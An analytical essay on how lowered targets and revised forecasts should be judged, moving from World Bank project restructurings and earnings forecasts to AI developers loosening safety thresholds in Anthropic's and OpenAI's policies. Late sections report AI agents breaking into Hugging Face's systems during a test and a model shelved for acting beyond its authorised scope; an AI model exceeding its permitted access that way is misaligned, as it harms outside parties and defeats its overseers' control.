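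Martin and colleagues found that both ratings rose after a restructuring and stayed higher over successive reports. Early restructurings led to longer-lasting gains than late ones, and "Level I" restructurings, the more far-reaching kind, had larger effects than "Level II" adjustments. The World Bank's *Why detours improve development outcomes*, an article by two of the researchers, calls the improvements "clear and persistent" but does not give their size in rating points, so they could be small.

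The main difficulty is that the rating for development objectives measures progress towards the project's current objectives, which a restructuring can change. Suppose two projects each promised toilets to 100,000 people and are both on course for 60,000, so staff give both a poor rating. One lowers its target to 60,000 and its rating improves, while the other keeps its target and its poor rating. Matching would credit the restructuring with the whole difference in ratings, although both projects will serve the same number of people.

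If a target is lowered by 39.2%, the median reduction in the EU figures, the result as a percentage of the target rises by 64% if the result stays the same. A project on course for 60% of its original target would be on course for 99% of the lowered one.

Martin and Han write in their article that restructuring is "not a cosmetic reset", but they do not describe any test against the original objectives. Such a test would also need data on what the projects delivered. The World Bank's *README for Reproducibility Package*, a guide to repeating the analysis, lists three main datasets, covering ratings, project characteristics and restructurings. It does not describe any of them as containing results measured against original targets.

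The Bank's verification report, *Neither Too Little, nor Too Late* (Ayala 2025), which has the same title as the study, confirmed that the code reproduces every table and figure. This makes a computing error unlikely, but the check didn't test whether a higher rating means better work. Outside researchers can't easily investigate that, because the main data are available only to World Bank staff. All of the ratings come from the Bank, and Martin directs its Outcomes Department.

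Most of the findings would make sense whether the projects really improved or merely got easier objectives.

| Finding | If the work improved | If the objectives became easier |
|---|---|---|
| The gains last | The new plan keeps working | The new targets stay in force |
| Far-reaching restructurings have larger effects | They fix more serious problems | They can remove more of the original promise |
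| Late restructurings have shorter-lived effects | Little time is left to improve the work | Few reports are left before the project closes |
| The rating for implementation progress also rises | Managers have got the work moving | The revised plan may have a slower schedule |

The rise in the rating for implementation progress is probably the best evidence of real improvement, because lowering the number of people a project is meant to serve does not by itself get a contractor back on site. But a restructuring often changes the schedule and closing date too, so a project that was two years late may be on time under the new schedule.

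Martin and Han argue, plausibly, that restructuring gets managers and government officials talking again, lets them question old assumptions and convinces them that the plan is achievable. Many people will have seen a stalled project start moving again once somebody admitted that the old plan was hopeless. The study gives reason to believe that restructuring often helps, but it cannot show how much of the improvement in ratings is real.

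A comparison of physical progress would be more convincing. If restructured projects started building toilets or training teachers faster than their matched counterparts, a change of target could not explain the difference. Researchers could also keep rating both groups against their original objectives. The Bank's reviewers already do something similar for projects with split ratings, but only after the projects close.

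### School pass marks and an outside yardstick

Another solution is to use a measure that the people lowering the target do not control. In the United States, each state runs its own school tests and sets its own pass marks, but the federal government also tests a sample of pupils in every state on a common scale, through the National Assessment of Educational Progress. If a state lowers its pass mark, more of its pupils will pass the state's test, but its results on the national assessment should rise only if its pupils have learned more.

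Suppose 40% of pupils pass a state's test, and their scores have a normal distribution. The state then lowers the pass mark by a quarter of a standard deviation. In the same year pupils improve slightly, by a twentieth of a standard deviation, on both the state test and the national assessment. (The figures are invented.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate the state reports | 40% | 52% |
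| Pass rate with the old pass mark | 40% | 42% |
| Pupils reaching a fixed level on the national assessment | 30% | 32% |

The state can truthfully announce that its pass rate rose by 12 percentage points, but about ten of those points come from the lower pass mark. If pupils had improved enough to raise the pass rate to 52% under the old mark, the share reaching the national level should have risen to about 41%. A rise of only two points would show that most of the reported gain did not come from better learning.

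The national assessment is much better at exposing a large false gain than at confirming a small real one. With a simple random sample of 2,000 pupils in each year, the change between two years would have a margin of error of almost three percentage points, so a real gain of two points could look like no gain. The state test and the national assessment may also cover different material, so pupils could improve at something that the state teaches but the national assessment barely covers.

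It also cannot determine where the pass mark should be. A state may have adopted a new curriculum, or found that its old mark failed many pupils who went on to do well in the next grade. Either could be a good reason to lower the mark, but the state would still be wrong to describe the resulting jump in the pass rate as progress.

If its test has stayed the same, a state can separate the two effects without the national assessment by applying the old pass mark to the new scores and publishing both pass rates. A similar comparison is possible for the EU's regional programmes, because the Commission's database contains yearly targets and reported progress for thousands of indicators. A researcher could compare each indicator's final result with its first target and count how many programmes met their revised target but missed the original one.

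## How should a lowered forecast be scored?

It makes sense to compare a final result with the first target, because a target is a promise. A forecast, however, should change when new information arrives. If a programme's main contractor goes bankrupt, a forecaster should lower her estimate the same day, even though the programme is still committed to its first target.

Treating a target as a forecast causes trouble for planners. If a programme's official target is to reach 100,000 people but its managers privately expect to reach 60,000, a water company that plans for the target may build a treatment plant two-thirds larger than it needs. A funder may also set a demanding target knowing that perhaps half of its programmes will miss it. Counting those misses as forecasting errors would be unfair, because nobody had predicted success.

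Honest revisions should also be unpredictable. A forecaster who expects to lower her estimate next month, and sees no real chance of raising it, should lower it now. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose she gives a programme a 90% chance of success and is waiting for a site inspection. If a good report would raise her forecast to 95% and a bad one would lower it to 20%, she must think there is a 14-in-15 chance of a good report. When the forecasts for many programmes mostly fall over time, the early ones were probably too high.

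### The Brier score

The usual way to score a forecast of a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster really believes that the probability is q but announces p, the score she should expect is

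q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster who now believes 20% but keeps saying 90% to avoid looking inconsistent should expect a score of 0.65, compared with 0.16 if she announced 20%.

Suppose a forecaster puts a programme's chance of meeting its target at 90% for 60 days and at 20% for the next 40, and the programme misses the target.

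| Period | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–60 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Days 61–100 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Average over 100 days | | 0.50 |

The average is (60 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.04) ÷ 100. It measures how accurate her forecast would have been, on average, for someone who consulted her on a randomly chosen day of the 100. The 0.81 is the score for her first forecast, made when the funder could most easily have changed the plan. Her final forecast scored 0.04, which is much more accurate, but it came when there was less left to decide.

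She gains by revising quickly. Her average would have been 0.27 if she had switched to 20% after 30 days, and 0.81 if she had never switched. Unlike the World Bank's weighting by disbursement, these weights don't depend on how fast the programme spends its money. But they treat every day as equally important, which may not suit a funder who had to make one big decision in the first week.

The earliest forecast has to stay on record because without it the forecaster would appear to have scored 0.04, the same as a rival who kept quiet for 60 days and then said 20%. Anyone comparing the two fairly would use only the days on which both had a forecast, and would also mention that the rival took no risk of being wrong for the first 60.

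A forecast of 90% can score 0.81 and still have been reasonable, because one in ten events with a 90% chance should fail to happen. A forecaster who says 90% and is right nine times out of ten will average 0.09. An evaluator needs a long series of forecasts to tell bad judgement from bad luck, but can ask whether a single revision was proportionate to the news. Lowering a forecast from 90% to 20% moves the odds from 9 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against. For that to be proportionate, the news must have been 36 times as likely if the programme was going to miss its target as if it was going to meet it. One late delivery of pipes would not be strong enough evidence, though a contractor's bankruptcy might be.

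The event being forecast must also stay the same. Suppose the funder lowers the target on day 60, and the programme meets the new figure but not the original one. If the scorer asks only whether the programme "met its target", the answer is now yes, and the original 90% forecast scores 0.01 instead of 0.81. The question should therefore name the figure and the date, such as "at least 100,000 people by 31 December". A forecast about the revised target needs its own score.

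### Earnings forecasts that companies talk down

The stock market provides thousands of examples of forecasts lowered shortly before the result. Analysts at banks and brokers predict a company's earnings per share each quarter, and investors compare the result with the latest prediction. The company's managers give analysts much of their information and can hint that a forecast is too high. If the analysts cut it far enough, the company can "beat expectations" in a bad quarter.

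In *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations*, Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (1999) examined 76,265 quarterly results from about 6,000 companies between 1983 and 1997. (The figures here come from the October 2000 version; the paper was published in a journal in 2002.) They compared each result with the earliest and latest forecasts for that quarter, which were on average 47 days apart. If analysts first forecast earnings of $1.00 a share and later cut that to $0.90, a company that earns $0.93 has missed the earliest forecast by 7 cents and beaten the latest by 3.

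| | 1983–1993 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Results below the earliest forecast | 53.6% | 43.4% |
| Results below the latest forecast | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| Of those below the earliest forecast, share that met or beat the latest | 29.9% | 44.6% |
| Of those that met or beat the earliest forecast, share below the latest | 19.5% | 12.4% |

If analysts were only responding to news, their revisions should turn misses into successes about as often as successes into misses. In the later period, they turned misses into successes more than three times as often as the reverse. Talking down forecasts would explain this, but so would managers adjusting the accounts to get just above the latest forecast. Bartov and colleagues think the evidence is consistent with both.

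To find out whether the practice helped share prices, they grouped companies by how far their results were from the earliest forecast, so that each group had similarly good or bad quarters. They then measured each company's share-price return from just before the earliest forecast until just after the results, adjusting for overall market movements. Companies that beat the latest forecast returned almost three percentage points more than similar companies that missed it.

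The gap was smaller among companies that had fallen short of the earliest forecast. Those that beat the lowered forecast lost 2.8% on average, and those that also missed the latest forecast lost 4.7%. Companies that exactly met a lowered forecast lost 7.4%, which is hard to explain. However, a regression on the whole sample showed a premium of about 1.6 points for just meeting the latest forecast, so the 7.4% may be weak evidence about the effect of meeting a forecast.

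Share prices fell when analysts cut their forecasts, but investors reacted about twice as strongly to a surprise on results day as to a revision of the same size. Talking down a forecast could therefore reduce the total fall. Bartov and colleagues' estimates imply that, for a $20 share, a 10-cent cut followed by earnings 3 cents above the new forecast would lower the price by about 0.13%. If the same 7-cent shortfall came entirely on results day, the price would fall by about 0.54%.

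Investors discounted the beats that looked managed, but only slightly. In another regression, the premium for meeting or beating the latest forecast was 4.4 points, and about half a point less when the company did so only because the forecast had been cut. The method can't distinguish forecasts that managers talked down from those that analysts lowered in response to real news, so the true discount for manipulation could be larger. In the abstract of their article published in 2002, Bartov and colleagues also describe the premium in managed cases as "somewhat smaller".

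Investors may have had a reason to be generous. Among companies that missed the earliest forecast, those that beat the latest one earned an average return on equity of 12.4% in the following year, compared with 4.3% for those that missed both. Share prices also showed no sign of reversing over the next three years, as they should have if investors had overreacted. Beating a lowered forecast was therefore some evidence of better future performance. But companies whose news was still getting worse on results day are a low standard for comparison, and both groups still had a disappointing quarter relative to the earliest forecast.

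#### Who gains from a beatable forecast?

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, looked for a motive for lowering forecasts. Company insiders, such as directors and senior officers, are often barred from trading the company's shares in the weeks before it announces results, so many sell just afterwards. They want a high share price when they sell, and a company about to issue new shares also wants a high price.

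The researchers found that throughout 1984 to 2001, the typical early forecast was too high and fell as the results approached. Until 1991, the typical final forecast was still too high. From 1992, it was slightly too low, by about one cent a share. Analysts who had merely been too optimistic would lower their forecasts towards the actual result, but would have no obvious reason to go below it.

In Richardson and colleagues' main sample of 53,653 quarterly results, companies met or beat the final forecast 66% of the time when insiders were net sellers in the 20 trading days after the results, and 54% of the time otherwise. Insiders might simply sell more after good results, so the researchers also looked at just the quarters that began with too high a forecast. Among these, the final forecast had fallen to or below the actual result in 27% of the quarters with net selling and 21% of the others.

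The link remained after the researchers allowed for company size, growth and profits. The evidence is still indirect, because they could see the forecasts and the share sales but not the conversations between managers and analysts. They also relied on Bartov and colleagues' measurement of the share-price reward instead of making their own.

Investors seem to have become more sceptical after Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals in the early 2000s. According to *Meeting Analyst Forecasts in the Post-Scandals World*, the premium for meeting or narrowly beating a forecast disappeared, and the premium for beating it by more shrank. Managers relied less on adjusting the accounts and more on guiding analysts. Yet meeting a forecast became a better sign of a company's future performance, even as investors may have started to discount it. This evidence comes from the first years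 after the scandals, and investors may react differently today.

### Grading a forecast its authors no longer hold

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario for the development of artificial intelligence from 2025 to 2027. In the scenario, AI systems go from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of people, during 2027. By early 2026 the authors expected this to take longer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project still graded the scenario as originally published, which is like keeping the 90% forecast on record.

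The project estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It could not use a Brier score because the scenario describes a single path and gives no probability for each step. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, leading AI companies reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value by October, so a rise that should have taken two months took about six. By this simple calculation, progress was about a third as fast as predicted.

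The project estimated that progress across all the numerical predictions was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged within categories first to stop that subject from dominating. Averaging the 15 individually would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. Choosing a method after seeing the results is generally risky, but the project chose one that made its scenario look worse, and it published the alternatives.

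The results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

Two of the grades depend on what counts as the original forecast. One is for the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. Progress was at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line on their published graph, which contained an error. The project reported both figures. The 0.66 is the fairer grade for what readers were told, though the 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

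The other concerns how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. The project's estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario, so there seemed to have been hardly any progress. This was mainly because the starting estimate had been too high. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that the scenario came out before METR published a study in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI coding tools. Correcting a wrong baseline is reasonable when judging a programme's improvement, but a forecaster's wrong starting estimate is itself an error and should count in the score.

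The project also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. These judgements are weaker evidence because they are self-assessments and phrases such as "frequently updated" are hard to get wrong. The project admitted that one passage, on how companies train a model to follow written rules, was already true when published.

The 65% was then used to adjust the dates. The events that the scenario placed in 2027 ran from about 21 to about 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved them further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

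Their personal forecasts were later still at that point. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Some newspapers compared the new forecasts with the old 2027 date and reported a long delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that this compared an old mode with a new median. The mode is the single most likely date, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. A reporter who quoted the mode one year and the median the next would report a three-year delay even though her forecast had not changed.

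The forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they have since moved slightly earlier. Neither change affects the 65% grade, because it applies to what they published in April 2025.

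## What happens when an AI developer loosens its own safety threshold?

An AI developer that loosens a safety threshold may release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back, whereas a forecaster who lowers an estimate changes only the estimate. A safety threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer says it will add safeguards, restrict release or stop. It pairs a trigger, such as the ability to break into well-protected computer systems without human help, with an action, such as keeping the model on an isolated network.

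A developer can loosen a threshold in two ways. It can raise the trigger, so that only a more capable model requires action, or it can weaken the action. Suppose a company says it will isolate any model that solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If it raises the figure to 70%, it no longer has to isolate a model that solves 60%. If it keeps the figure at 50% but replaces isolation with monitoring, the same model still crosses the threshold but gets a weaker safeguard.

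The threshold can also change in effect without anyone editing it, because someone has to decide whether a model has reached it. Suppose the company's experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has. The company has to act now if its policy is to act unless it can rule that out, but it can carry on if its policy is to wait until it is sure.

### The same danger under a different text

Lowering the sanitation target in Nairobi made the project look better, and no one lost a toilet as a result. An AI developer that loosens its own safety threshold also looks better, but the change can leave people without a protection they would otherwise have had.

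Suppose a model without safeguards has a 2% chance each year of helping somebody carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people, and safeguards would reduce the chance to 0.2%. (The figures are invented.)

| What the developer does | Does it comply with its policy? | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the trigger and adds the safeguards | Yes | 20 |
| Keeps the trigger and releases the model without them | No | 200 |
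| Raises the trigger and releases the model without them | Yes | 200 |

Raising the trigger turns a breach into compliance, but the model is as dangerous as before.

A shortfall in safety is also harder to make up than one in sanitation. A project that reaches half its sanitation target has still helped many people and can build the remaining toilets next year, but half the safeguards may achieve very little if an attacker needs only one gap. A developer also can't recall a model once somebody has stolen it. The people at risk are mostly outsiders who never agreed to the looser threshold.

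The original threshold may have been wrong. Developers set their first thresholds with little evidence and, like other programmes, can have good reasons to correct them. But a developer that loosens a threshold should be able to show that the danger is smaller than it thought, not just that the old rule was hard to follow.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

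Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic reworded parts of the new text in April.

| | 2023 policy | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic commits to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic remains "free to take measures such as pausing", even where the policy doesn't require it |
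| If competitors are level or ahead | The commitment still applies, except in an extreme emergency | The commitment to pause no longer applies |
| Future safeguards | Required at each level | Goals in a published roadmap, which Anthropic can change |
| Reporting on risk | Evaluations of each model against its level | Regular risk reports covering all released models, some with outside review |

The new wording on pausing comes from Anthropic's own change log, and the description of the rule on competitors comes from City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. This is a clear case of weakening the action, because a company is always free to pause its own work and saying so commits it to nothing.

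Anthropic had already qualified its old promise before 2026. In October 2024 it added a footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made competition part of the main rule.

Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked, improve what had not and make its decisions more transparent. It had hoped that similar policies would become industry standards or shape new laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes its conclusion that only some of this had happened. City AM adds that Anthropic blamed slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety.

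The best argument for the change is about marginal risk, the danger one more model adds when similar models are already available. Suppose a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards, and it causes the 200 expected deaths in the earlier example. If Anthropic also released a model without safeguards, the total might rise only to 220, because most attackers could already use the rival's. A pause would then save 20 lives. If Anthropic could save more than 20 by staying at the front of the field and influencing its rivals, pausing would do net harm.

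This argument works only if the rival's model is as dangerous. It also gives every developer the same excuse, so a company that sees itself as level with its competitors never has to stop first. The argument applies much better to misuse than to models that cause harm themselves. In July 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Another company's unsafe model doesn't reduce that kind of risk. If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

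In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a bad promise may be worth withdrawing and thanks Anthropic for saying so in advance. He objects that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

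He also points to a tension in the new policy, which now lists separately what Anthropic will do itself and what the whole industry should do to keep the risk acceptable. If the industry list describes what safety requires, a developer that does less falls short by its own account. Anthropic could reply that the industry list would work only if everyone followed it. But that is a reason to report the gap, and the new risk reports are a suitable place to do it.

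### A longer series of revisions

Version 3.0 was the largest of several changes, and they did not all make the policy weaker.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Doubled the interval between routine evaluations from three months to six | Weaker action |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from a security standard | Weaker action |
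| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the general commitment to pause and added risk reports | Weaker action, more disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power to approve outside reviewers | Stronger oversight |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Depends on the wording |

In 2024, Anthropic extended its evaluation interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It had disclosed that it finished one round of evaluations three days late because its staff took extra time to test the models properly. Better tests are a good reason to allow more time, but a three-day delay is weak evidence that the company needed three more months, and a model can improve a great deal in that time.

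Anthropic did narrow its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, as reported. The standard is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covers, but version 2.2, effective from 14 May, also excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections.

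Anthropic called this a minor revision. The trigger did not change, but the company no longer had to defend the model against a skilled employee acting alone. A World Bank reviewer would be suspicious of a project that changed its target eight days before the deadline, and this change deserves the same suspicion, although the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. The accurate claim was that Opus 4 met the standard as amended the previous week. According to Mowshowitz, version 3.0 requires protection against insiders again.

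Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also found that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. The promise included writing "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to ASL-4. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had published broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic's main list of policy versions did not highlight the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the list discussed it.

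Anthropic has since improved its record-keeping. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and date of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a January 2027 target for developing an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with about five months of outside attempts on its biological weapons filters. Because the original wording is still there, readers can judge whether that comparison meets the goal.

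### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 of its safety policy described the threshold as compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers thought this meant doubling researchers' productivity, and others thought it meant doubling the overall rate of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant overall progress, and called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

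The two readings can set very different thresholds. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' ideas and half from growth in computing power. Doubling the researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only 50%, and they would have to become three times as productive to double it. If Anthropic had always meant overall progress, it did not raise the trigger, but it did settle the ambiguity in favour of the reading that is harder to meet.

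The version in force from July 2026 also specifies a demanding baseline. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic will treat the threshold as met when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. If progress had averaged 10 points a year on some index but had run at 14 in its fastest period, doubling the average would mean 20 points and doubling the fastest rate would mean 28. (These figures are invented.)

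In early November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing group METR, thinks the company had already met it. She bases this on a METR investigation that she took no part in, and she has read only the public version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises METR's main finding, which was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is close to the policy's test but not the same, because AI was already helping researchers a year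 earlier.

Few outsiders can settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, but Anthropic still wrote the threshold, holds the evidence, and decides whether it has crossed the threshold and what others may see.

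Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic later activated part of its policy, in November. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models.

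Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's first step of 14 days is at most a quarter of what its chief executive thinks appropriate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that a self-improving series of models might need six more generations to reach a decisive level, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

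A company that had dropped its promise to pause still delayed its next model nine months later. This supports Anthropic's view that a flexible policy can restrain it. But the delay does not make up for the lost promise, because the managers who chose it can also end it.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is structured similarly to Anthropic's policy. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company released it two days after announcing the result. A reader who remembered the original framework might think OpenAI had broken its own rule.

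| | December 2023 framework | April 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Risk must be "medium" or lower after safeguards | A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Developing a model further | Risk must be "high" or lower after safeguards | A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too |
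| Persuasion | Covered | Handled under other policies |

The two versions use "critical" differently. In 2023 it could describe the risk that remained after safeguards, and OpenAI could not further develop a model whose remaining risk was critical. In the version announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it describes what the model can do, and development can continue if the safeguards are good enough. The 2023 rule might therefore have allowed Astra too, if its safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to medium.

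OpenAI still loosened its framework in the 2025 version. It replaced a fixed grade with the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which leaves more to its own judgement, and removed persuasion from the framework. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

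OpenAI made all these changes almost 17 months before it released Astra. OpenAI doesn't appear to have raised the trigger when the model reached it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the Critical level as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) uses much the same test to explain why Astra qualified.

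OpenAI also acted before it was certain. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists tighter isolation and encryption among the new restrictions. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers.

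OpenAI seems to have applied the rule as written, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it applied the rule well. The company released Astra 27 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level, and it made the final judgement itself that the safeguards were sufficient. The order of events is also a problem. The framework requires safeguards during development, but OpenAI paused some Astra work because it did not yet meet the new requirements. Astra may therefore have had Critical capabilities for some time before all the protections were in place.

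OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president for research and safety, as saying that staff could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the rewrite involves tougher safeguards. But a framework with more safeguards can still be looser if they take effect at a higher level of capability, so the first thing to check is whether the definition of Critical has changed from the 2025 version.

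### The model OpenAI held back

The best evidence that a developer can keep to a standard under commercial pressure is OpenAI's reported decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but in late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent that goes beyond its scope might, for example, change files that its user asked it only to read.

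This was an alignment failure, meaning the model did not do what its developers and users intended. Because the problem was not a new capability, OpenAI could not have solved it by moving the Critical threshold. It could have relaxed its alignment standard or called the failures minor, but it apparently did neither. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

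OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release is stronger evidence than a promise would be, because the company made a sacrifice while its rivals were launching new models every few weeks. Any developer can publish a strict threshold while its models are far below it.

The delay was short, however. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the time Anthropic's shares began trading in November. If the newer model passed the tests that its predecessor had failed, holding back GPT-6.1 worked as a safety threshold should. If OpenAI changed the tests or the pass mark before the release, the release is much less reassuring. The simplest check would be to publish both models' results on the September tests, with the pass mark that applied then.

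OpenAI has also tightened its procedures. Each model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These require the developer to show that a model is safe, instead of leaving critics to show that it is dangerous, as engineers at NASA once had to.

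### The *Challenger* precedent

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA and the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known for years that gas was damaging the rings.

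The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote an appendix called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that the criteria for approving flights had gradually loosened. When a shuttle came back with damaged rings, managers took its safe return as a reason to accept similar damage next time. On one flight, gas eroded a ring a third of the way through, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

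An AI developer can loosen a safety threshold by raising the trigger or by weakening the action that follows. NASA did both with the space shuttle. It raised the trigger by accepting as normal O-ring damage that it had once counted as a fault. It weakened the action by waiving a launch constraint that officials had imposed in July 1985 because of the O-rings. The constraint should have stopped flights until the problem was solved, but officials waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

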